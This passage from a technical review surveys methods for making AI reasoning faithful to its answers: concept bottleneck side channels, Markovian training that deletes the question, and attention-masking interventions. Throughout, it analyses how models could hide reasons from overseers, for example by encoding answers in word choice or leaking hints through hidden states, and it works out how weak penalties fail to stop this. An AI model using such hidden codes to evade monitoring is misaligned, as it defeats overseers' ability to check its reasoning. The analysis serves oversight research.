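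Both modes use the same label predictor, so the reader trains alongside the full model, which can let a private code develop. To guard against this, Debot and Marra round every concept to present or absent before passing it to the label predictor, and they stop the label's gradient from reaching the concept predictor.

### What the penalty changes

The experiments covered several side-channel designs on two tasks. In CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs, the models predicted whether a face was labelled male, young or attractive from other attributes, such as blond hair, that do not fully determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits' identities, which are enough to determine the sum.

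Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both tasks. These included the MNIST-Addition models with a neural network as label predictor, which used the side channel even though they could have added the two digits from the concepts. With the penalty, these models kept their high accuracy and stopped relying on the side channel. Training for accuracy alone evidently doesn't make a model rely only on the concepts, even when they are enough for the task.

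The size of the change in SIS is harder to judge. For penalized models, Debot and Marra learn the fixed value of z during training. For unpenalized models, they generally use the average of the side channel's values, which the label predictor may never have received as input. Some of the disagreement in the unpenalized models could therefore come from the unfamiliar input.

On CelebA, models could be trained for agreement with little loss of accuracy. Among models with a linear label predictor, Debot and Marra compared the most accurate one trained with the penalty, which scored 84.75 percent, and the most accurate one trained without it, which scored 84.94 percent. The unpenalized model put many of its largest weights for predicting "young" on unlabelled side-channel numbers, while the penalized model put its large weights on concepts such as grey hair. The penalized models also responded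 more to corrected concepts, as one would expect if they use the concepts more.

A simpler method, side-channel dropout, sets the whole side channel to zero at random during training. On CelebA, it raised SIS only to the point where accuracy would have begun to fall, while the penalty could raise it further. This is probably because dropout trains the model to do as well as it can both with and without the side channel, but has no loss term for the difference between the two outputs. If the concepts alone give "young" a probability of 0.4 and the side channel correctly raises it to 0.9, dropout leaves that gap in place.

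Kalampalikis and colleagues found that more dropout increased the concepts' share of the total contribution to predictions. But on datasets with missing concepts, their models stayed about as accurate as an ordinary network even at dropout rates near 1. On the clothing data, the models can't reach that accuracy without the side channel.

### When the reader is too weak

Even on MNIST-Addition, models with simple label predictors could not achieve both accuracy and agreement. They were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The concepts determine the sum, so the failure cannot be due to information missing from the concepts.

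Debot and Marra explain this with a task that has two yes-or-no concepts, c₁ and c₂. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers 1 if the result is positive. To match XOR, it would need positive results for (1,0) and (0,1) and negative ones for (0,0) and (1,1). No choice of weights works, because the first two results and the last two both add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative.

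A side channel solves this problem without adding any information about the label. One of its numbers can stand for "c₁ and not c₂" and another for "c₂ and not c₁", so the linear predictor only has to detect whether either is on. The full model is then always right, while bottleneck mode is right in at most three of the four cases. If the cases are equally common, SIS cannot exceed 75 percent.

The divergence is just as misleading here. Under the usual log loss, the best linear reader gives each label a probability of 0.5 in every case. The KL divergence from a near-certain full model is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although I(X;Y|C) is exactly zero. All of the measured mismatch comes from the linear reader's limitations. A strong penalty would push the model to give up correct answers that follow from the concepts.

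A neural network could predict the label correctly on XOR, but people could not easily follow how it gets from concepts to label. Debot and Marra call the two goals representation interpretability, where predictions rest only on named concepts, and functional interpretability, where a person can understand the rule that combines them. A label predictor can sometimes be both simple enough to understand and strong enough for the task. One of their models uses logical rules and failed on MNIST-Addition because it did not learn good ones. When they supplied rules from a decision tree, it reached near-perfect accuracy and SIS.

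An earlier measure treats XOR differently. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) defines a completeness score as I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), the fraction of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. To estimate it, they train a small network to guess the side channel from the concepts. In the XOR case, that network could reconstruct both hidden numbers, so the score would be 1. Debot and Marra object that a model can get a perfect completeness score while its label predictor ignores every named concept and relies on one opaque number computed from the same information. A low SIS with a high completeness score therefore suggests that the label predictor needs improving more than the list of concepts does.

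### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry information about the label that its name does not suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Both modes assume that this does not happen. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the concept predictor scores fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, the label predictor can tell the two animals apart. Degenerate rationales encode the label in a similar way, through commas and full stops.

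Joint training encourages such codes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), jointly trained X-ray models with a single concept had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, depending on the concept. Predictors given the true value of the same concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Joint training with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so the single jointly trained value held nearly as much information about the grade as all ten together.

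Leakage also occurs when the concept predictor never trains on the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so they could not help tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received the scores still told them apart with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The "is a 4" score reflects how much an image looks like a 4, which depends on the digit it shows.

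In the extreme case, a model can classify well even when its concept names are meaningless. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out that many recent models use one linear layer to compute concepts from image features and another to compute labels from concepts. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the concept layer need not constrain the predictions. Such models scored over 85 percent on a 100-class image benchmark with random strings of letters as their "concepts". They have no side channel, so default and bottleneck mode are identical and SIS is 100 percent by definition.

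Rounding scores to present or absent, as Debot and Marra do, removes the fur-and-tail code, but it does not guarantee that a concept's score reflects the feature it is named after. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, in which every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whether or not the feature is visible. A network can therefore recognize the species first and then fill in that species' usual concepts.

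The audit separates this from the use of a side channel. A concept embedding model, whose side channel consists of internal vectors, identified 76.91 percent of birds. A simple classifier given only the model's concept scores identified 69.68 percent, or 69.54 percent when the scores were rounded. So about seven points came from outside the scores, and most of the rest was available within them. Yet classifiers given the concepts that human annotators had marked for each photograph reached only 37.5 percent, far below the result from the model's scores. That figure is not a firm ceiling, because the annotations are noisy, with one annotator per image.

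Saralajew and colleagues then tested which parts of the image the scores depend on. When they blurred the body part that a concept describes, the embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. In a second model, they restricted each concept to small patches of the image, and the accuracy obtainable from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the model often based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the bird's head.

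Researchers now have direct tests for leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) takes the information each predicted concept carries about the label, subtracts the information the true concept carries, divides by the label's entropy H(Y), and averages over concepts. Because this score measures each concept separately, it can miss information encoded only in how two concepts' scores compare. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains models on concept labels shuffled among the images, so that accuracy above chance cannot come from the concepts' meaning. A label-free model of the linear type that Tapli and colleagues criticize leaked strongly.

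### Whether some hidden information is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck model identified 47.61 percent of species. A model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers identified 73.31 percent and predicted the concepts about equally well. Training also penalized this model for wrong labels when it was given the true concepts, so it still responded properly when a user corrected its concept predictions. On average, about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also in the strict model's top five, nearly the same overlap as between two strict models trained from different random seeds.

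This is good evidence that a side channel need not displace the concepts. If correcting a concept changes the label, then that concept matters (the property called necessity in a chain of thought), but other information may matter too. About 26 points of that model's accuracy came with information that the concept list cannot explain. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to identify birds, but not to an overseer checking for hidden reasons.

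The same issue arises in language models with named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which computes each prediction as a sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled features and a residual. A penalty pushes the residual towards zero, but its gradient updates only the unlabelled features, training them to absorb whatever the labelled concepts leave out. The penalty can therefore reach zero while much of the prediction comes from unlabelled features. The paper's measure of concept contribution counts both labelled and unlabelled features, so a high value does not show that a person could read the reasons for the output.

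## Language models that answer after the question is removed

An agreement term discourages a model from using the bypass, but deleting the question before the model answers removes the bypass. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*. They call the models Markovian because the answer depends only on the current state, the reasoning text.

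Removing the question before the answering step makes the full model and the readable pathway the same computation, so the divergence between them is zero whatever the text contains. The chain is also complete by construction, because the answering step never has access to the prompt. It is still uncertain how much the deletion reduces accuracy and what kind of text the model learns to write.

### How Markovian training works

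The model receives a question and an instruction to work through it in a fixed number of tokens. The training program then discards the question and gives the written reasoning to the same model as a new input. The model starts afresh because its activations from the writing stage also contain information about the question. Viteri and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems that translate a question into code and run it, whose reasoning is limited to what a formal language can express.

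The reward is

reward = ln π(answer | text) − ln π′(answer | text′)

Here π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original model, and text′ is what the frozen copy wrote about the same question. If the model in training gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 from its own text and the frozen copy gives it 0.05, the reward is ln 12, or about 2.5 nats.

Although the frozen baseline appears in the formula, it has no effect on the update and only helps to track progress. Each training batch contains several texts about a single question and one baseline text, so the formula subtracts the same baseline from every reward. The algorithm then standardizes the rewards within the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives the same result with or without the baseline.

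The gradient has two terms, because the model that earns the reward also computes it:

gradient of expected reward = average of [ reward × ∇ ln u(text | question) + ∇ reward ]

In this formula, u(text | question) is the probability that the model writes a given text. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second holds the text fixed and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives the correct answer after reading that text. The reader therefore trains alongside the writer, which can allow a private code to develop between them.

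Dropping the second term reduced mean accuracy on five tasks from 66.6 to 62.0 percent. The term helped most on long sums, raising accuracy from 81 to 98 percent, but it lowered accuracy by about five points on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

The last term of the loss is 0.1 times the KL divergence from the trained model's distribution over texts to the original model's. It penalizes texts that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

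### The accuracy cost

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and compared it with a variant that used the same settings but could still see the question when answering. The untrained column gives the original model's accuracy. The margins are half-widths of confidence intervals and mostly reflect the limited number of test questions.

| Task | Text limit (tokens) | Untrained | Question deleted | Question visible |
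|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 100 | 19.6 | 57.1 ± 2.7 | 63.3 ± 2.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 | 36.1 | 79.9 ± 4.6 | 78.6 ± 4.7 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 150 | 21.4 | 55.5 ± 2.5 | 68.7 ± 2.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 50 | 18.0 | 42.3 ± 5.6 | 43.3 ± 5.6 |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 150 | 1.0 | 98.0 ± 1.9 | 97.0 ± 2.4 |

According to the abstract, deleting the question lowers scores by about 3 to 4 percentage points on average, but this average includes a 13-point loss on MMLU. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from GSM8K. The differences on the other three tasks are well within the margins of error.

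A likely reason for the loss on MMLU is that many of its questions test recall. A model that can reread the question and the four options can often answer in one step, whatever its reasoning text contains, and deleting them prevents this. But some of the loss may come from the training algorithm. In the paper's ablations, one variant, Unnorm, reached 62.8 percent on MMLU, while another, which used a running average of past rewards as its baseline, collapsed to zero on GSM8K and SVAMP. Because the results are this sensitive to the algorithm, a single pair of runs cannot show precisely how much the deletion lowers accuracy.

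Part of the large gains over the untrained model came from learning to reach an answer within the 150-token limit. The untrained model scored below 25 percent on MMLU, which is what guessing among four options would give. In one example, it spent its 150 tokens on general advice about how to add numbers and never added any.

Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, improved from 13.0 to 71.6 percent on GSM8K and from 31.8 to 60.5 percent on MMLU, but stayed at 0.5 percent on the sums. Viteri and colleagues give no results for a Qwen model that could see the question, so these figures show that the method works on a second model, but not how much accuracy that model loses when the question is removed.

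In another task, the model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens, and then predicted the next 100 tokens of the article. The model that could no longer see the passage when predicting did better than the one that could, with an average log-probability of −2.56 compared with −2.90. A model that can see the passage has strictly more information, so its lower score must be due to training. This is another sign that the comparisons partly measure how well each training run went.

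### Damaging the text

If the answer depends on the text, damaging the text should make the answer worse. Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced letters or digits, and cut text from the front or the back, each at five levels of severity, and compared how much each model's performance dropped.

On Wikipedia, the Markovian model's log-probability fell by 0.24 nats more than the other model's at the mildest level and by 0.98 nats more at the most severe. On the question-answering tasks, its accuracy also fell further than the other model's, with average differences of 25.0 percentage points on ARC, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU.

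Most of this follows from the design, because once the entire text is deleted, the Markovian model has no information about the question, while the other model can still read the question. The test confirms that the deletion works, but it doesn't distinguish a text whose steps matter from one in which only the stated answer matters.

The sums are more informative. On these, the Markovian model was 1.5 points less sensitive than the other model, and both lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters were replaced. A model that can see fifteen numbers but can't add them in one step already has to rely on its text, so deleting the question added little to that reliance, as He and colleagues' experiments with erased chains would suggest.

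On ARC, the extra loss was 43.9 points when the researchers cut text from the front and only 6.9 points when they cut it from the back. This suggests that the Markovian model often states its answer near the start of its 50 tokens and gives any reasons afterwards. If so, the answering step requires the text, but the model chose the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

Viteri and colleagues say that their constraint makes the text sufficient to produce the answer, but that a model could in principle work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification.

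### Copying the question

A model can also get around the deletion by copying the question into its reasoning. The training program deletes the original, but the answering step still receives the copy and can work from it. If the reasoning text C contains the whole prompt P, the conditional mutual information I(P;A|C) is zero for any answer A. The reasoning is complete in this sense, even though the computation that leads from question to answer is as hidden as before.

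None of the question-answering limits is tight enough to stop a model from copying the question into its text. In one GSM8K problem from the paper, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The problem is 33 words long, so it fits easily into 100 tokens. The trained model's text restates both facts, divides 120 by 10, subtracts 12 from 120, and gives the answer, 108. The text includes the working, but a reader able to do the two steps internally could have answered from the restated facts alone.

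In the Wikipedia task, the model's text has to be shorter than the passage, and the model copied what it could. In one example, the passage breaks off mid-word after the letters "an". The model's text repeats the passage with some phrases removed and ends at the same two letters, which help to predict that the continuation starts with "d". This text reads more like an abridged copy than the summary of key scientific content that Viteri and colleagues describe.

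Copying the question into the reasoning helps a model only if it can work out the answer in the answering step. Before training, Llama tended to list the numbers in a sum and then give a wrong total, because it could not add a long list internally. This earned little reward, and training replaced it with a running total that anyone can check. Training would not have put the same pressure on a model that could add the list in one pass.

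In the exam example, where a professor favours option B, a verbatim copy of the question would include the professor's remark. An overseer would then know that the answering step had access to the remark, but not whether the remark decided the answer.

A tighter limit would make copying harder, but it would also leave less room for reasoning. *The Markovian Thinker* splits long reasoning into chunks, each with access to only a fixed number of earlier tokens. Its method, Delethink, works on models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, one of which was trained on chains of up to 24,000 tokens. Delethink discards old reasoning to save computation, so the paper does not test what happens when the question is removed.

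### The case against private codes

Viteri and colleagues give four reasons to think the model does not develop a private code: the text is short, the model can do little computation before it starts to write, the KL penalty keeps the text close to ordinary language, and other models can use the text.

The length limit is a good argument only for the Wikipedia task, where 50 tokens cannot hold the 100 tokens the model must predict. Viteri and colleagues accept that it does not apply to question answering, where the answer is much shorter than the text. A choice among four options needs just two bits, which a model could convey by choosing between "so" and "therefore" at two points, just as a rationale generator can signal a label with a comma or a full stop.

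For question answering, they rely instead on limited computation. To hide the answer in its choice of words, the model must know the answer before it finishes writing, and on hard problems a few forward passes may not be enough to find it. Experiments on smaller models support this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6 percent on GSM8K with written steps and 5.2 percent after training to answer without them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict up to eight tokens ahead from a model's internal states and found that the states generally held little information about the later reasoning, except in tasks with a regular structure, such as deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones.

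This argument was never strong for ARC and MMLU, where many questions require knowledge more than step-by-step reasoning. It is now weak for arithmetic too, since GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing out any steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long people take on tasks that OpenAI's Astra solves half of the time without a chain of thought. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all of the test tasks. The same researchers had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

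Even where the argument holds, it rules out only the possibility that the chain encodes an answer the model already knows. He and colleagues prove that when a chain raises accuracy above a task's ceiling, its tokens must build on one another over many steps. But a model could write its intermediate results in encoded form and use them to continue the calculation.

Limiting the computation behind each token might restore the premise. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learns to stop partway through its 28 layers when the next token is easy to predict. At the setting the researchers chose, the model skipped 6.4 percent of its layers on average, less than two per token, and its coherence score fell from 8.9 to 7.5 out of 10. A setting that skipped 22.4 percent reduced the score to 1.1. These results are preliminary and come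 from before the reinforcement learning that is meant to make the model stop earlier, but at both settings the model still does most of its hidden computation.

The KL penalty discourages a code only weakly. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write "so" and "therefore" at each of the two points. Using these choices to signal one of four options adds 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 nats, to the KL divergence. The penalty is 0.1 times this, or about 0.14. A reader who has learned the code can go from a probability of 0.25 on the correct option to nearly 1, which raises the reward by about 1.39 nats. Standardization divides this gain by the standard deviation of rewards in the batch, but the penalty would outweigh the gain only if that standard deviation were above 10 nats.

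Stating the answer outright incurs an even smaller penalty, since the original model already writes sentences like "the answer is B". The penalty therefore favours answer copying over a private code, which fits the published examples. It doesn't prevent copying the question either, because the original model often begins by restating the problem. The penalty can only keep the text close to the original model's habits, so if a developer starts from a reasoning model whose chains already omit or disguise its reasons, it helps preserve that habit.

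Newer models can also shape their reasoning text more deliberately. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's system card for Astra puts chain-of-thought controllability at 60.9 percent, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show that training would lead a model to use this ability to write its reasoning in code, but the Llama model that Viteri and colleagues studied probably had much less of it.

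### Transfer to other readers

The best evidence against a code comes from giving the texts to other models. While Llama trained on GSM8K, Viteri and colleagues had Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 score the correct answers using Llama's texts. Averaged over three training runs, the rewards computed with all three models rose along with Llama's own. On Wikipedia, Mistral's texts also became more useful to Llama. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, never trained with Llama, so it could not have learned a code that Llama developed between writing the texts and answering from them.

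The result shows that the texts help models other than Llama, but not that those models followed the reasoning. When a text ends by saying that the frog weighs 108 more pounds, GPT-2 can give 108 a high probability by repeating the number. Of the three, GPT-2 is the least able to do the arithmetic itself, so its improvement is the most likely to come from copying answers stated in the texts.

Viteri and colleagues report transfer as reward curves rather than accuracies, so it is hard to tell how much of Llama's gain the other models share. Even if accuracies showed that the other models gained less, the reason would be unclear. Part of the text could be in a code they can't read, or they could just be worse at the task. A weak label predictor causes the same problem in concept models. This ambiguity grows as the model writing the text gets stronger and the models reading it stay the same.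 Even perfect transfer would not rule out a second message, hidden in the choice of words, that doesn't affect the answer.

Cutting the text before it reaches the answer would be a harder test. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) includes a similar test in the training reward by having other models continue from the first half of a chain. The reward for being easy to follow conflicted with the reward for being correct, and when training combined them, the total reward rose but correctness stagnated. Training a model to write text that other models can continue may therefore limit gains in correctness, a problem that Markovian training avoids by letting the text state its conclusion.

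### Separate stages in frontier models

The Markovian results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With frontier models, researchers have so far tested the reasoning text or rearranged the model's input, but have not trained the model to answer from the text alone. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from frontier models' reasoning and also presented each sentence alone. It concludes that most of the models write "decorative" reasoning, in which single steps are seldom needed, though some models trained with reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. The answer can also stay the same after a sentence is removed because another sentence repeats its content.

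Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, applied a related design to frozen copies of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task is to find the general rule behind a few examples. In this method, hourglass reasoning, one call to the model writes a description of how to parse the examples and some working notes. A second call uses both to write the rule, and the program then discards the notes. A third call turns the description and the rule into code or a written plan, and a fourth revises them if the result fails on the examples. No call has access to another's conversation.

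On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles unrelated to the ARC science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6 percent with hourglass reasoning and 51.9 percent with ordinary self-correction in a single context. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.4 and 54.4 percent. On linguistics puzzles, GPT-5.5 did worse with hourglass reasoning (46.5 percent) than with a plain prompt (58.3 percent). The method used two to three times as many tokens as self-correction, so extra computation may explain part of the gains.

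In hourglass reasoning, every call receives the original examples again, so each stage can use them and ignore the written rule. The method therefore doesn't impose a bottleneck in the sense of Markovian training. Zhu calls its bottleneck soft and says that it carries no formal guarantee.

In an ablation, Zhu withheld the description and the rule from the revising stage, leaving only the examples and the failing code. GPT-5.5's score fell by only 2.5 points, and Gemini's rose by 10.4. When the models instead wrote the same rule inside one continuous context, they scored 41.5 and 31.6 percent, respectively, below ordinary self-correction. Separating the stages evidently helps these models find rules, but the revising stage does not depend on the readable rule. The design also discards the working notes, which an overseer might want to read.

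*HybridThinker* (2026), which compresses reasoning chains into special memory tokens, reports that a model relies too much on the original text during training if it can still access it, so the compressed route gets too little training. It therefore blocks direct access to the text for some steps and allows it for others. Jia and colleagues also block the direct route from question to answer, but only while the weights are updated, so the finished model can still use the question and avoids the drawbacks of deleting it.

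## Blocking the route from question to answer during training updates

The models that Jia and colleagues train can see the question whenever they write text or answer, both during training and afterwards. The training program blocks or weakens the direct route from question to answer only while it updates the weights. The method therefore succeeds only if the finished model has learned to rely on the text it writes even when it could still use the question.

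### Measuring reliance on the text

Hints can reveal such reliance only on tasks where someone has planted one. Jia and colleagues therefore built metrics that measure the chain's sufficiency, completeness and necessity on any task.

The sufficiency metric is H_q(A|C), the entropy of the prediction that an outside model q makes after reading the chain.

The other two properties require a way to cut one route while leaving the other open. A transformer computes its attention weights from scores, one for each earlier token, and setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt in this way gives the distribution p(A|C), and blocking its attention to the chain gives p(A|P). Two metrics compare these with the model's normal answer distribution:

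direct effect = KL( p(A|P,C), p(A|C) )

chain effect = KL( p(A|P,C), p(A|P) )

The direct effect should be low if the chain is complete, and the chain effect should be high if the chain is necessary. The direct effect is the agreement term from the general template, where the masked run serves as the readable pathway.

When a model's weights are unavailable, an experimenter can compute both metrics on a separate open-weight model that reads the first model's prompt, chain and answer. The chain effect then means little, because if the second model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, hiding the chain barely affects it, even if the first model needed its chain.

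The remaining metrics use gradients. For each token t, let g_t be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The prompt share is the sum of g_t over the prompt, divided by the sum over the prompt, chain and answer. The chain share is the sum over the chain, divided by the same total. If the chain is faithful, the chain share should be high and the prompt share low.

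These shares have weaknesses too. Madsen and colleagues point out that a gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing a token. The shares also depend on length. If a prompt has 100 tokens with a gradient of 2 each and the chain has 300 tokens with a gradient of 1 each, the prompt share is 0.40, ignoring the answer's own tokens. If the chain grows to 900 tokens with the same gradients, the prompt share falls to 0.18, although no prompt token has become less influential.

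### Testing the metrics on hinted questions

To check the metrics, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B hinted questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four frontier models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen's chains acknowledged it in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3 percent, so a good metric should rate Qwen's chains as more faithful.

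The entropy metric and both gradient shares ranked the two models correctly. The chain effect ranked them in the wrong order, since hiding the chain changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, and the difference was statistically significant. This may be because the test included only cases where the model had followed the hint. In those cases, the model may well give the same answer straight from the prompt, whether or not its chain admits to using the hint.

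With only two models to rank, a random metric would get the order right half the time. The check is therefore stronger evidence that the chain effect can mislead than that the other metrics are reliable.

The direct effect has a different problem. In a model trained to repair code, it depended strongly on the entropy of the model's normal answer, without consistently rising or falling as entropy increased. The prompt share varied much more smoothly over the same range. Jia and colleagues conclude that a large KL divergence can partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions, and they treat the gradient shares as their main metrics.

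KL divergence has no upper limit, which causes problems when the full model assigns an answer a probability close to 1. If the masked run's probability for that answer falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the divergence doubles from about 4.6 to 9.2 nats, although the answer is very unlikely under the masked run in both cases. Reinforcement learning often produces models this confident.

### Using the masked divergence as a training loss

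A designer could add λ times the direct effect to the training loss, which Jia and colleagues do not do. One risk is that the model reduces the penalty just by becoming less confident. Suppose the full model gives an option a probability of 0.99 and the masked run gives it 0.6, so the divergence is 0.46 nats. If the full model's probability drops to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the divergence falls to 0.09, even though the text is no more informative.

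Some of the measured disagreement may come from the masking itself rather than the bypass, because a model doesn't normally answer with the prompt masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that removing part of an input gives a valid measurement only if the model has trained on inputs with parts removed. Otherwise, the change in output partly reflects how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, make a similar distinction for a model's internal components. Replacing a component's output with a fixed value deletes information, but the new value can also give later layers misleading information, an effect they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. When GPT-2-small had to complete sentences with the right name, the best constant for the median component caused 11.1 percent as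 much damage as setting the output to zero. The figure does not carry over to masking attention to a prompt, which is a different operation, but it shows how far off a measurement of this kind can be.

More direct evidence comes from *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method that masks the answer's attention to the question every time the model answers. Without further training, the mask lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge from 72.8 to 66.6 percent. After fine-tuning that included practice at answering without the question, the model scored 74.8 percent with or without the mask. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, fine-tuning reduced the drop caused by the mask from 4.8 to 2.4 points. Fine-tuning also changed the reasoning chains, so the practice may not explain the whole improvement. Still, disagreement between a model's masked and unmasked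 answers before such fine-tuning clearly overstates how much is missing from its written reasoning.

The mask can also hide a bypass. Wang and colleagues note that it does not remove information about the question from the model's internal states at the chain's positions, because the model computed those states with access to the question. A chain may read like ordinary algebra while these states contain the professor's remark, which can then influence the answer. The masked run is therefore not strictly a readable pathway. Under a penalty on the direct effect, a model could reduce the divergence to zero by moving the remark into these states without changing the text.

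This difference between masking and deletion had little effect on accuracy in Wang and colleagues' comparison. With the same fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.8 percent on ARC-Challenge with the question masked and 85.6 percent with it deleted, a gap of six questions out of 500. On such questions, the chain's words seem to contain nearly everything the model needs. A hint that takes only one word to convey could still pass through the states.

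### Four changes to the weight update

Jia and colleagues train with a form of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. Like Markovian training, it standardizes the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Their four interventions change only how the program uses the samples and standardized rewards to update the weights.

The update mask applies the attention mask during the update:

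score(answer token → prompt token) = −∞

The training program recomputes the probability of each sampled answer with the prompt hidden, so it can raise that probability only by making the model better at answering from the chain of thought. This resembles the part of Markovian training that holds the chain of thought fixed and trains the model to answer from it. The drawback is that the model samples each answer with the prompt visible, but the update uses the answer's probability with the prompt hidden.

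The gradient mask avoids the mismatch. The model computes everything as usual, and the mask blocks only the gradient that would flow back from the answer to the prompt through attention, so the update cannot directly strengthen this connection. But the model can still attend to the prompt while it predicts the answer, so the update never trains it to predict the answer without the prompt.

CoT Gradient restricts which token positions can change the weights. A linear layer in the network computes Y = XW + b, where X has one row for each token position and W contains the weights. CoT Gradient splits this into

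Y = (chain rows of X) · W + (all other rows of X) · W_frozen + b

W_frozen has the same values as W, so the output is identical, but no gradient reaches the weights through W_frozen. The loss on the answer still trains the model, because its gradient flows back through attention to the chain positions and updates the weights through them. But the same weights process every position, so what the model learns at the chain positions also changes how it handles the prompt and the answer.

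The fourth method, FACT (faithfulness-adversarial CoT training), makes the prompt a less reliable source. It estimates which small change to the prompt's internal vectors would most increase the loss, and then updates the weights with that change in place:

change = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's vectors)

Each number in those vectors moves by ε in the harmful direction. The experiments used an ε of 0.05 for the smaller models and 0.2 for the largest. This disturbance should harm a model that answers mainly from the prompt more than one that answers mainly from its chain of thought.

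None of the four methods rewards the model for disclosing anything, so the text of the chain probably changes indirectly. As the answer comes to depend more on the chain, chains that contain the information needed to produce the answer earn more reward in later samples, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes them more common. This would favour both honest disclosure and answer copying, since either supplies that information. The experiments do not isolate this mechanism.

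Other methods use attention to change the reward. AtManRL, described by Parcalabescu (2026), learns an attention mask that identifies the chain tokens most important for a correct answer, then adds a reward based on their importance to the usual reward for correctness. Unlike Jia and colleagues' method, this puts direct pressure on the wording of the chain.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains models on moral argumentation, takes the opposite approach, applying the reinforcement learning gradient to the answer tokens but not the reasoning tokens. After this training, the answers repeated less of the reasoning's wording. Shared wording is only a rough sign of faithfulness, but the result is consistent with the idea that the choice of which tokens to train with the reward affects how closely the answers match the reasoning.

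### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

The first experiment trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75 percent of the time. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so it could score about 75 percent by repeating the guess without doing any arithmetic.

Ordinary training led the model towards this shortcut. Accuracy levelled off near 75 percent, and the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, while its chains seldom contained the guessed number. Accuracy also levelled off near 75 percent with most of the four interventions, but all of them substantially increased the share of chains containing the guess. CoT Gradient was clearly more accurate than the other methods when the guess was wrong, so in this experiment it partly prevented the shortcut as well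 as making it more visible.

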